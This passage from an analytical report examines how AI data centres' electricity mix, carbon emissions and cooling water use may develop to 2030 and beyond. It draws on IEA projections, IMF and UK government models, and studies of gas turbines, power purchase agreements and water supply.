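The IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, which uses the agency's 2025 scenarios, estimates the mix of sources that supplied data centres in 2024. The table compares that mix with the IEA's April 2026 projection for 2030. Total generation for data centres rises from 460 TWh in 2024 to a little over 1,000 TWh in 2030. These figures are higher than data centres' consumption because power lines lose some electricity.

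| Source | Share in 2024 | Output in 2030 (TWh) | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 27% | 360 | About 35% |
| Gas | 26% | 340 | Just over 30% |
| Coal | 30% | About 210 | About 20% |
| Nuclear | 15% | Nearly 120 | About 11% |

In the 2025 version, renewables met nearly half of the added demand up to 2030, and gas and coal met over 40%. The mix looks slightly dirtier in the newer figures, where renewables supply about 40% of the growth in generation for data centres between 2025 and 2030, a little over 200 TWh out of roughly 500 TWh.

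At typical rates of about 950 g/kWh for coal and 400 g/kWh for gas, data centres' 2030 electricity mix would emit around 335 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Coal would supply a fifth of the electricity but cause about 60% of those emissions. Most of that coal is burned in China, where coal supplies nearly 70% of data centres' electricity because most sites are in the east of the country. In the United States, gas is the largest source, at over 40%. Europe's mix is much cleaner, and the IEA expects renewables and nuclear to supply 85% of its data centres' power by 2030.

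The IEA mostly assigns each data centre the generation mix of its local grid, so these figures don't mean that data centres will cause 200 TWh of new wind and solar generation. When a grid gets more solar farms for any reason, part of their output counts as supply for data centres. Nuclear output for data centres rises from 75 TWh to nearly 120 TWh by 2030, before small reactors can contribute much. Much of that increase is probably power from existing reactors, which the calculation reassigns to data centres as they take a larger share of the grid's output.

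In the 2025 version of the IEA's projection, small nuclear reactors and more renewables cause coal to decline after 2030. That version also showed emissions falling slightly between 2030 and 2035, but the IEA's newer figure for 2035, about 350 million tonnes, shows little sign of that fall.

### How these assumptions could fail

New wind and solar farms could arrive late. Congress made that more likely in July 2025, when it passed a tax law that ends federal credits for new projects unless they began construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027. Projects that met the deadline should keep opening for a few years, so any slowdown would show most clearly around 2030. Wind and solar farms also have to wait for grid connections. If gas plants had to replace 100 TWh of the expected 360 TWh, emissions would rise by about 40 million tonnes a year, or by 95 million if coal plants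 replaced it.

American policy has moved towards fossil fuels. The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025) reported that President Trump had signed measures to expand coal mining and use, partly, he said, to power data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that US policy changes had led to the approval of many natural gas projects that year.

Gas may be too expensive to generate as much electricity as forecasters expect. In 2026 the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. Prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest level since 2022–2023, and several countries switched from gas to coal, according to the IEA. American power companies had already switched some generation to coal in 2025, when domestic gas prices were high, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met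 by diverse range of sources*. Generating 50 TWh from coal instead of gas adds about 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

But expensive gas also makes renewables more attractive, and the IEA credits their continued growth with limiting the effects of the shock. Evans says the crisis is speeding up electrification. That should help the climate overall, but it means data centres will compete with more electric cars and heaters for the same clean power.

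The supply of turbines also limits gas power. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total, implying about 130 GW of orders worldwide. The leading makers can produce 50 to 60 GW a year, so they would need more than two years to fill that year's orders. Only about 10% of the American orders were for turbines that would power data centres directly, although another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand.

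The turbine shortage threatens the gas projection less than it seems to, because existing plants can supply some of the extra electricity by running for more hours. The projection requires gas output for data centres to rise by about 170 TWh by 2030, equal to 19 GW running continuously. The extra hours tend to come from older, less efficient plants, so the electricity would probably be supplied, but with higher carbon emissions.

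The assumption about nuclear power hardly affects 2030 but matters a good deal for 2035. If small reactors arrived five years late, gas would most likely replace them in the United States and coal in China. For every 10 GW of missing reactors, gas plants would have to produce about 79 TWh a year, emitting some 32 million tonnes of CO2.

### Gas plants on the data centre's own site

Developers plan over 100 GW of gas plants dedicated to data centres, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. Most of these plants may never open. The IEA tracked 63 of them by satellite, totalling 50 GW. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share of capacity where work had not started fell from nearly 90% to 75%, but the share close to completion stayed at about 5%. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres by 2030.

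These plants need so many spare turbines because a data centre typically requires power at least 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year, while a gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. The table shows the effect for a one-gigawatt site that needs ten 100-megawatt turbines, assuming each is available 95% of the time and fails independently of the others.

| Turbines installed | Extra capacity | Chance that at least ten are available | Time short of power per year |
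|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 60% | About 3,500 hours |
| 12 | 20% | 98% | About 170 hours |
| 14 | 40% | 99.96% | About 4 hours |
| 16 | 60% | 99.9994% | About 3 minutes |

The site therefore needs 60% more capacity than its demand. The IEA calculates a range of 30% to 70%, depending on the size and reliability of the turbines. If the gas pipeline failed, all sixteen turbines would stop, so some owners also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

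All this spare equipment makes the electricity expensive. Assuming turbines are available 85% of the time, the IEA estimates a cost of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, about three times the lowest prices large industrial customers pay for grid power there. A developer might still accept this, since electricity is a small part of an accelerator's cost.

The spare turbines add little carbon because they burn nothing while idle. The IEA assumes the running turbines turn 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, which works out at about 500 g/kWh. That is higher than the present average for data centres, about 360 g/kWh. Large modern gas plants also emit less than these turbines because they make extra electricity from their exhaust heat.

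The IEA estimates that on-site gas could serve 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand in 2030, after allowing for the overbuild. At an average load of 70%, those data centres would use 55 to 123 TWh a year and emit 28 to 61 million tonnes of CO2, roughly 10% to 20% of what all data centres may emit by then. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

Some of these plants will be temporary. The largest site so far to rely mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, started with over 400 megawatts of gas turbines and cut back when it got a 150-megawatt grid connection with batteries. Other plants may become backups once their sites connect to the grid. How much the plants emit over their lifetimes depends on whether their sites get those connections.

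### What technology companies buy

The industry looks much cleaner when judged by technology companies' power purchase agreements (PPAs). In 2025 they signed renewable PPAs for data centres covering more than 40 TWh, about 40% of it in the United States. In Europe the annual volume grew from 1.5 TWh in 2021 to nearly 15 TWh. The IEA expects the electricity contracted under renewable PPAs to equal half of what hyperscale and colocation data centres use by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2021.

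Renewables physically supplied only 27% of data centres' electricity in 2024, partly because the renewable power that companies buy is often generated elsewhere or at other hours.

The deals for 45 GW of small modular reactors are larger but much less certain, and the IEA describes them as conditional. Those reactors could produce about 355 TWh a year, roughly as much as all the renewable power the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Developers also have about 5.6 GW of on-site gas plants under construction, an eighth of the reactors' planned capacity, which should produce electricity years earlier than the reactors.

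### Average and marginal carbon intensity

Estimates of the same data centre's emissions could be very different depending on whether they use the grid's average or marginal carbon intensity. The average is the grid's total emissions divided by its total output, while the marginal is the extra emissions from supplying one more kilowatt-hour.

Suppose nuclear plants and wind farms produce half of a grid's electricity, and gas plants produce the rest at 400 g/kWh. The grid's average carbon intensity is 200 g/kWh. If a new data centre opens, the reactors and wind farms can't produce any more, so the gas plants burn more fuel and the marginal intensity is 400 g/kWh. A data centre that uses 0.88 TWh a year would emit about 175,000 tonnes by the average method and 350,000 by the marginal one.

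Marginal intensity can also be lower than the average. On a windy night, a grid operator may have to switch off wind turbines because nobody needs their power. A data centre that uses power that would otherwise go unused causes almost no emissions.

Over several years, higher demand also changes which power plants investors build. A data centre that leads someone to build a solar farm has a smaller long-run effect on emissions than the extra gas burned in its first year would suggest, while one that leads a utility to build a gas plant raises emissions for decades. This long-run effect is the best measure for comparing AI's futures, but nobody can observe it because it depends on what people would have built without the data centre. Forecasters usually use average grid emissions instead, which probably understate the emissions from rapid growth where gas or coal plants meet the extra demand.

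### Buying the output of an existing nuclear plant

A contract to buy clean electricity cuts emissions only if it leads to clean generation that would not otherwise exist, a condition known as additionality. A contract with a new wind farm may meet this condition if the developer could not get a bank loan without it, but one with a wind farm that already has plenty of willing buyers does not.

In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Talen Energy's existing Susquehanna nuclear plant. If its data centres used all of that power for 90% of the year, they would take about 15 TWh. The reactors would produce no more than before, so the grid's other customers would need 15 TWh from other plants. If gas plants supplied it at 400 g/kWh, emissions would rise by 6 million tonnes a year. Amazon could still report almost no emissions from its electricity purchase under market-based accounting.

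The result changes if the plant would have closed without the deal. Other customers would then have lost the 15 TWh anyway, and gas plants would have emitted the same 6 million tonnes to replace it. In that case the data centres would add no emissions, because their contract would keep the reactors open.

Demand for electricity is growing quickly, so a working nuclear plant would probably have found other buyers. The first calculation therefore seems more accurate, although the added emissions would be smaller if the deal helped pay for new clean plants or to keep the reactors running longer.

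Microsoft has a better claim to be adding clean electricity to the grid. In 2024 it agreed to buy about 835 megawatts from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner, Constellation, plans to restart in 2027. At 90% output, the reactor would add about 6.6 TWh a year that the grid does not have now.

### Yearly and hourly matching

Most companies that claim to run on clean power match their purchases to their consumption over a year. A data centre that uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day, could buy the same amount from a solar farm that produces 240 megawatt-hours an hour for ten hours. All its electricity would count as clean under yearly matching, but the solar farm would cover only 1,000 of the 2,400 megawatt-hours, or 42%, at the time they are used. The grid would supply the other 1,400 during the other 14 hours.

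At 400 g/kWh, the night-time electricity causes 560 tonnes of emissions a day. The solar farm also sends 1,400 surplus megawatt-hours to the grid during the day. If that surplus replaces gas power, it avoids 560 tonnes and the yearly claim is about right. On a grid that already has more solar power than it can use at noon, the surplus avoids no emissions.

Hourly matching removes this problem because a company must buy clean power for every hour it uses electricity. Google and Microsoft aim to do this by 2030. The IEA calculates that a company can match up to 80% of its hours with wind, solar and batteries at a cost broadly similar to yearly matching. The remaining hours cost more to match because the company needs enough storage, or a source such as nuclear or geothermal power, to cover long periods without sun or wind.

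Hourly matching does not guarantee additionality. Amazon's nuclear contract would match most hours very well because reactors run day and night, but it could still push other customers towards gas.

### Moving data centres to cleaner grids

Most forecasts vary demand but treat the power supply in much less detail. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies both. It combines the IEA's four data-centre cases with nine climate policy scenarios, ranging from no new policy to immediate emissions cuts to limit warming to 1.5°C, for a total of 36 futures for 2030. For each future, it compares building new data centres near existing hubs with sending the computing work to places with more available power.

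Their optimisation model selects the cheapest sites within limits on grid capacity, gas pipelines, water, land and fibre-optic cables, and requires most services to respond within a tenth of a second. If companies keep building near existing hubs, between 10% and 15% of the world's data-centre capacity still faces connection delays in 2030. Moving the work away from those hubs brings over 95% of the delayed capacity online.

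It also cuts yearly emissions from new data centres from 185 million tonnes to 115 million, of which 13 million comes from sending the data. Most of the saving comes from building in Canada instead of the United States. Some moves raise emissions, because the model minimises cost rather than carbon. Moving capacity from Europe to North Africa, for example, adds 17 million tonnes a year.

The Canadian saving may be overestimated. Qu and colleagues attribute it to Canada's grid, whose emissions per kilowatt-hour are more than 60% lower than those of the US grid. But if new data centres used hydropower that Canada would otherwise export, American gas plants might have to replace those exports, as they might replace Susquehanna's output.

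Construction costs fall by 44% to 47% compared with building on-site generation near the hubs, or by about $8 per watt in the slow-growth case. These figures leave out servers and accelerators. A complete one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion to $50 billion, so the saving of about $8 billion is nearer a fifth of the total.

Stricter climate policies also lead to more connection delays, a less expected result. They bring more wind and solar farms, which need more transmission lines, leaving less grid capacity for data centres. A government could therefore have cleaner electricity but fewer data centres for some years, unless it also built more lines. Qu and colleagues give emissions as an average with a range, not for each of the 36 futures, so their results don't show how much of the variation comes from demand and how much from climate policy.

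### High demand on a clean grid in Britain

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) estimates that AI computing could cause between 34 and 123 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over the ten years to 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the country's projected total.

The model starts from the number of accelerators needed to meet demand, converts it into electricity use, and multiplies that by the grid's emissions in each year. It also includes emissions from making hardware and data centres, but not from mining critical minerals or disposing of old equipment. Its four scenarios pair demand with supply:

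| Scenario | Demand for AI computing | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Close to the government's plan, below 50 g/kWh by 2030 |
| Medium | Medium | The government's standard emissions factors |
| High | High | Britain misses its 2050 net-zero target |
| High with decarbonisation | High | Same clean grid as in the low scenario |

DSIT concludes that emissions will be towards the bottom of the range if the government's plan for the grid succeeds. A simple calculation makes that plausible. In the highest forecast, the computing equipment in Britain's data centres grows more than sevenfold, from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 13.6 GW in 2035. Running continuously on a grid emitting 50 g/kWh, 13.6 GW would use 119 TWh a year and emit about 6 million tonnes. The 1.8 GW would emit almost as much at 360 g/kWh, the world average for data centres.

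The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of a cleaner grid, because the clean high-demand scenario also assumes more efficient cooling and networking. Few countries plan to clean up their grids as quickly as Britain.

### The IMF's model of prices and emissions

Data centres can also change emissions by raising the price of electricity and making the economy grow. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studies these effects with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model of the world economy. The model divides the world into 25 regions, each with 36 industries that buy from one another, and calculates the prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

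In their model, the researchers made the information technology industry more productive until its electricity use matched forecasts for 2030. In those forecasts, data centres' electricity demand grows by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. The researchers then simulated the same AI boom under present energy policies and with subsidies for wind and solar power. In further runs, they limited the growth of renewables or allowed no extra investment in power lines.

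| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity supply in 2030 | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Rise in electricity prices, no added limits | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Rise in electricity prices, both limits | 8.6% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Rise in greenhouse gas emissions in 2030, no added limits | 5.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% |

Power lines affect electricity prices more than renewables do. Without more power lines, AI companies have to take electricity from other users, and energy-intensive factories suffer most.

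Worldwide, the boom adds 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2025 and 2030 under present policies, and 1.3 billion with the subsidies. Total electricity supply is the same in both cases, so the 24% difference comes from the mix of power sources. Stronger policies could cut emissions further, because the modelled subsidies are modest. With them, wind and solar in the United States replace only 58 TWh of other generation, while the boom adds 525 TWh of supply.

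Data centres alone could not plausibly add 1.7 billion tonnes. If their emissions rose steadily from 175 to 300 million tonnes a year, they would add roughly 0.4 billion tonnes in total over those years. Much of the rest probably comes from faster economic growth, since the boom adds half a percentage point a year to world growth in the model. That gain depends on how Bogmans and colleagues chose to represent AI. Their model also keeps nuclear and hydropower at their baseline output, which rules out one of the ways companies hope to make their electricity cleaner.

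### Whether AI speeds clean investment or locks in fossil fuels

Rich customers can support new energy technologies while they are still expensive. Technology companies have signed contracts for advanced geothermal power, a record-sized battery and small nuclear reactors. If the first projects work, later ones should be cheaper for everyone.

However, a gas plant that opens in 2029 could still be running in the 2050s. Its owner will want to use it for as long as its revenue covers fuel and maintenance costs, even if new solar power has become cheaper than new gas. Utilities that build for data centres may also have less money and fewer engineers for other projects.

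The IEA's 2025 scenarios partly support the worry that faster growth in demand will mean a larger share of electricity from fossil fuels. Up to 2035, fossil fuels supply about 15% of the added electricity in Headwinds, 28% in the Base Case and 35% in Lift-Off. When demand grows faster, long queues hold back new wind and solar farms, and existing gas and coal plants fill most of the gap. Emissions in Lift-Off peak later than in the Base Case, at nearly one and a half times the level. However, fossil fuels also supply 35% in the High Efficiency Case, where demand is lower than in the Base Case.

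Until about 2030, the evidence for greater fossil fuel use is stronger, because gas plants are already being built and the small reactors are not due to start before then. The benefits to clean technology could be larger in the long run if the conditional contracts go ahead.

### Whether demand or carbon intensity matters more

The table gives data centres' emissions in 2035, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, for several levels of demand and carbon intensity. The first three rows use the IEA's 2026 scenarios. The last row uses the extrapolation of 50% annual growth and covers only AI-focused data centres. A carbon intensity of 100 g/kWh is about the most that Fan and colleagues' carbon budget for 1.5°C would allow, 290 is close to the IEA's central projection, and 400 is typical of gas power.

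| Demand in 2035 | 100 g/kWh | 290 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds, 942 TWh | 94 | 273 | 377 |
| Base Case, 1,193 TWh | 119 | 346 | 477 |
| Lift-Off, 1,637 TWh | 164 | 475 | 655 |
| Growth of 50% a year, 3,531 TWh | 353 | 1,024 | 1,412 |

In the bubble future, demand matters more than carbon intensity at first, because a crash can reduce electricity use within months while a grid takes years to change. By 2035 carbon intensity probably matters more. If a crash also delayed clean power projects and data centres still emitted 360 g/kWh, emissions in Headwinds would be about 339 million tonnes, almost as high as in the Base Case, so the climate would gain very little from the collapse in investment.

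In the lasting-technology future, rising demand causes the growth in emissions up to 2035, but governments can change the result most through carbon intensity. Reaching 100 g/kWh by then looks unlikely, since coal would have to almost disappear from the grids of eastern China. A range of 200 to 400 g/kWh is more realistic. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes Base Case emissions by about 240 million tonnes, while the gap in demand between Headwinds and Lift-Off changes them by about 200 million. After 2035, cleaner power could stop emissions from growing. If demand kept rising by 5% a year, carbon intensity would have to fall by 5% a year to hold emissions steady, reaching about 135 g/kWh in 2050.

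In the transformative future, demand matters more unless nearly all the new supply is clean. To keep the emissions of AI-focused data centres at 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, their electricity would have to emit no more than about 100 g/kWh in 2035 and 13 g/kWh in 2040. Even at 100 g/kWh, generating the 26,800 TWh that AI would use in 2040 would emit 2.7 billion tonnes, about 15 times what all data centres emit now.

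## How cooling and water use differ between the futures

Cleaner power plants would cut AI's emissions, but its servers would still give off the same amount of heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts has to get rid of almost 100 megawatts of heat, day and night. Its owner can remove that heat by evaporating water or by using more electricity. The choice depends on the climate, the chips, and how much water and power are available locally.

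### How heat leaves a chip and a building

Most data centres cool their chips with air. In the usual layout, which *Pursuing a hierarchical taxonomy in a water-cooled data center room* describes, racks of servers stand in rows. Cold air enters the front of the racks and leaves hot at the back, and an air handler cools it and sends it round again.

Liquid can carry the heat instead. With cold plates, a pump pushes coolant through a flat container on top of each chip. With immersion cooling, whole servers sit in a tank of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. In two-phase immersion, the fluid boils on the hot chips and then condenses.

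At this point the heat is still inside the building. Several kinds of equipment can release it outdoors:

- A cooling tower lets warm water trickle through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it.
- A dry cooler works like a car radiator and uses no water, but the outdoor air has to be cooler than the liquid in its pipes.
- A chiller is a large refrigerator that can push heat out on a hot day. It uses far more electricity than fans do, and still needs a tower or dry cooler to release the heat.
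- Evaporative assistance uses sprays or wet pads to cool the air entering a dry cooler, usually only in hot weather.

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a cooling tower that worked entirely by evaporation would consume about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat removed.

Companies that advertise closed-loop liquid cooling usually mean the pipes inside the building, so the site may still evaporate water outside. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana campus that recirculates the water cooling its servers, but whose owner has still reserved 30 million litres a day, mainly for evaporative cooling in hot weather.

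### Why AI racks need liquid

The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. In 2020 a rack of Nvidia's accelerators held 32 chips and drew about 13 kilowatts. A rack from its Blackwell generation holds 72 chips and draws 130 kilowatts, and one from the Rubin generation is due to draw 600 kilowatts.

Air cooling generally stops working above about 50 kilowatts per rack, according to *Toxicological and environmental evaluation of the two-phase immersion cooling fluid HFO-153-10mczz-E*. A 130-kilowatt rack would need about 7 cubic metres of air per second if the air warmed by 15°C as it passed through. Two litres of water per second could carry the same heat.

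Han and colleagues note that even liquid-cooled AI racks release around 20% of their heat into the air. For a 600-kilowatt rack that would be 120 kilowatts, more than air could remove, so liquid will have to cool more of the components. The IEA expects many data centres to keep traditional designs or combine them with liquid cooling, because ordinary servers don't need liquid.

Liquid cooling can also save water, because it works at higher temperatures. If the coolant left the servers at 45°C (an illustrative figure), outdoor air at 35°C could still cool it without a chiller or evaporation. The saving is smaller if the owner still uses evaporative cooling towers to reduce electricity use.

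### Saving electricity or saving water

Han and colleagues collected figures from company reports for American data centres in 2024:

| Companies | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscale companies, average | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| The hyperscale company with the most computing | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| The hyperscale company with the lowest PUE | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Seven colocation companies, average | 1.35 | 0.65 |
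| The colocation company with the highest PUE | 1.46 | 0.29 |

The two hyperscale companies have almost the same PUE, but one consumes eight times as much water per kilowatt-hour. Their sites differ in climate and equipment, so the similar PUEs don't show that a data center can save water without using more energy. Nevada offers a better comparison, because one company runs both a mostly dry-cooled site and a mostly evaporative one there. The dry site's PUE is 6.4% to 10.2% higher over the year.

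Technology companies report that evaporative cooling can cut a site's electricity demand by 25% to 35%, especially in summer. The saving may be smaller for AI servers that tolerate warm coolant.

Saving a lot of power on hot days would matter most to a developer short of grid capacity. Suppose a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment peaks at 157 megawatts with dry cooling and at 110 with cooling towers, about 30% less. With towers, a 157-megawatt grid connection could support about 143 megawatts of computing equipment, so a shortage of power can make companies want more water for cooling.

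### One site under two cooling methods

The example below uses the same 100 megawatts of computing equipment, running at full power all year. It assumes a PUE of 1.10 and a WUE of 1.5 for cooling towers, and a PUE of 1.19 and a WUE of zero for dry cooling. Power plants consume either 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour, an illustrative figure for a grid that uses little water, or 3.5 litres, roughly the average implied by a study of American AI servers. Water figures are in millions of litres a year.

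| | Cooling towers | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the whole site (GWh) | 964 | 1,042 |
| Water on site | 1,314 | 0 |
| Water at power plants, 1 litre per kWh | 964 | 1,042 |
| Total water, 1 litre per kWh | 2,278 | 1,042 |
| Water at power plants, 3.5 litres per kWh | 3,373 | 3,649 |
| Total water, 3.5 litres per kWh | 4,687 | 3,649 |

Dry cooling uses less water in total on both grids, even though power plants use more water to generate the extra electricity it needs. It would use more in total only if the plants consumed more than about 17 litres per kilowatt-hour. But the site needs 79 GWh more electricity a year, and generating it would emit about 28,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 360 g/kWh.

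A single total for water use can hide where the water comes from. Power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink, often from another river basin, while data centres mostly use treated water from the local supply. Harvard researchers therefore treat the two uses as separate problems, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

The site also withdraws more water than it consumes. As water evaporates from a tower, minerals build up in the water that remains, so the operator drains some of it and adds fresh water. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of 12% for other users of public water supplies. At 75%, the example site would withdraw 1,752 million litres and discharge 438 million to the sewer.

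### What the scenario studies found

Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, estimate the water footprint of AI servers in the United States from 2024 to 2030. They use the capacity of an advanced chip-packaging process, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC almost entirely controls, to work out how many AI servers manufacturers can build. They then estimate how much electricity and cooling water the servers use in each state, and how much water power plants use to supply them. Their five scenarios vary chip supply, power per server and adoption.

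The average footprint over those years ranges from 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year, with 860 billion in the middle scenario. Since the number of servers keeps growing, the figure for 2030 alone would be higher. Power plants account for 71% of the total.

The estimate for water used on site looks too high. In the middle scenario it is about 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, nearly three times the average of 0.55 that Han and colleagues found for hyperscale companies. Xiao and colleagues didn't know which cooling systems the sites used, so they averaged the best and worst practices. With the lower figure, the total would fall from 860 to about 700 billion litres.

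They also tested how much the footprint could change:

| What changes | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the servers | −52% | +354% |
| Cooling and server efficiency | −32% | +36% |
| Growth of renewables on the grid | −2.5% | +2.0% |

Location matters so much mainly because of hydropower. The study counts water that evaporates from reservoirs as part of the electricity's footprint, so West Coast states score well on carbon but poorly on water. But a reservoir loses about the same amount whether or not a data centre buys its power, so the worst case probably overstates the effect of a new site.

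Berkeley Lab also estimates that most of the water is consumed at power plants. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023 and another 800 billion indirectly. The indirect figure works out at about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Microsoft researchers compared air cooling, cold plates and both types of immersion over a data centre's whole life, from mining the raw materials to disposing of the equipment. Compared with air cooling, the three liquid methods reduced water consumption by 31% to 52%, energy demand by 15% to 20% and greenhouse gas emissions by 15% to 21%. Switching to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85% to 90% with any of the four methods.

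The comparison covers ordinary processors, but the researchers expect similar results for AI chips. The fluids currently used in two-phase immersion are PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that regulators in Europe and the United States may restrict.

Xiao and colleagues find that advanced liquid cooling saves only 2.4% of AI servers' water. This contradicts Microsoft's result less than it appears to, because Microsoft's researchers replaced air cooling completely, while Xiao and colleagues tested how much more immersion cooling owners might install in AI data centres that were already fairly efficient.

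### Newer projections for 2030

Newer projections are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Tech Thirst*, by Le and Selvaraju, gives figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy that include only cooling water, according to Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. Megaproject's *Data centre electricity demand set to nearly double* gives a forecast for American sites. Tom's Hardware's *AI is set to consume up to 600 billion gallons of water* reports a much higher figure for AI, but most of that water is used to generate electricity.

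| Source | What it covers | Water consumed in 2030 (billion litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Megaproject | On site, United States | About 130 |
| Han and colleagues, no improvement in water use per kWh | On site, United States | 230–420 |
| Le and Selvaraju | On site, world | 388–644 |
| Tom's Hardware | AI, mostly at power plants | Up to 2,270 |

If water use per kilowatt-hour fell by 10% a year, the estimate by Han and colleagues would fall by about half, and Megaproject's figure would be close to the bottom of their range. Rystad's range is equivalent to 0.53 to 0.87 litres per kilowatt-hour if computing equipment uses as much electricity as in the IEA's Base Case. American hyperscale companies already average about the low end, so reaching it doesn't require new technology.

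### Why a small national share can overwhelm a town

US data centres account for less than 0.1% of the country's water use, according to McKinsey's *Keeping cool in the data age*. They are not about to cause a national water shortage, but about 40% of them are in areas of high water stress, and water is much harder to move over long distances than electricity.

In The Dalles, a small city in the dry part of Oregon, Google's water use more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024. It reached about a third of the city's supply, over 300 times the national share, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). The city plans to enlarge a reservoir on federal land, which would normally require federal approval.

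Data centres use from about 1,000 to 15 million litres of water a day, depending on the site, according to the Pacific Institute (2026). Use at a single site also varies through the year. One AI data centre in Wisconsin has asked for up to 2.6 million litres a day, although it would use about 87,000 on average. The local water system has to be large enough for the hottest day, when households also use more and rivers may be low.

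Few water systems have much capacity to spare. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average American system could treat 2.7 million litres a day more than its customers used at peak. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling needs between 2 and 9 million litres a day at peak, and more in hot climates. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 23 million litres a day, which the county could not supply.

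A data centre that can't get water may use dry cooling instead. It then appears in the statistics as needing almost no water, even though the shortage has increased its demand for electricity from the grid.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money for the technology companies. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that American data centres could need by 2030 at up to $58 billion, though the figure is nearer $10 billion in most of their cases. Four companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. But the Indiana campus may have to wait until 2031 for its full water supply, and finding and developing a new water source can take a town 20 years.

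### What each future changes

None of these studies models water use after an AI crash, so this account of the bubble future is inferred. Evaporation would fall roughly in line with the heat from the servers, so if AI servers used 38% less electricity, as in the earlier crash example, the towers cooling them would evaporate about 38% less water. Megaproject reports that new AI campuses are designed with closed-loop cooling, unlike most existing data centres. If construction stopped, the older sites would therefore supply a larger share of computing. Their owners might keep cooling towers running because water is usually cheap compared with electricity.

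A crash could also leave towns paying for water systems they no longer need. Newton County expects its upgrades to raise water rates by 33% over two years unless it finds outside funding. If the new customers never arrived, households would cover more of the cost.

The evidence for the lasting-technology future is better, though it consists of projections. Informed Infrastructure's *New Data from Global Water Intelligence Reveals Impact of Hyperscale Data Center* reports a forecast that on-site water consumption will rise by just over 50% by 2030 while capacity doubles. Each unit of capacity would then use about 25% less water, a fall of 5% to 6% a year. If that rate continued after 2030 and electricity use grew by 5% a year, as in the Base Case, on-site consumption would stay almost level. Owners would replace old equipment gradually, so some towns would still face high summer demand for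 years.

The evidence is mixed on whether the need for land and power quickly would push developers into hot or dry places in the transformative future, as people often expect. The IEA examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States and found that 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. That counts against the idea that developers are moving to empty deserts, but a city can be short of water too. In the study by Qu and colleagues, which limits water use to what each region can spare, the preferred locations are Canada and the Nordic countries, which are cold, and the Arabian Peninsula, which is one of the hottest and driest places on Earth.

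Rapid growth could also fill the best locations. Xiao and colleagues recommend Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota for their low water stress and plentiful wind and sunshine. Under that plan, AI servers in Texas might need another 74 to 178 TWh a year, compared with the 139 TWh generated by all the state's renewables at the time. This suggests that later projects would have to accept worse sites, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

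Even with extreme growth, AI cooling would use a fairly small share of the world's water. If AI used 26,800 TWh in 2040 and every site had cooling towers like those in the example, the sites would withdraw about 49 cubic kilometres a year, a little over 1% of what the world withdraws now. But supplying individual sites would be difficult. A campus with 5 GW of computing equipment, running at full power and cooled by towers, would withdraw an average of 240 million litres a day, nearly seven times the spare treatment capacity of an average American water system serving over 500,000 people. Most campuses of that size would probably have to use dry cooling for much of the year. At the PUE values in the example, that would take about 450 MW of extra power per campus.

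## Whether AI's effect on the rest of the economy outweighs its own footprint

The ways people use AI could change energy use by more than data centres consume. If AI makes workers more productive, the economy grows and uses more energy. AI can also save energy by helping people run factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently, and it may help engineers make clean technology cheaper. Oil and gas companies use similar tools to extract fuel at lower cost.

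In an IMF simulation, an AI boom added 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over five years, about four times what data centres alone could plausibly add. Longer-range studies differ on how large AI's indirect effects will be, and even on whether they will raise or lower emissions.

### How the En-ROADS simulator represents AI

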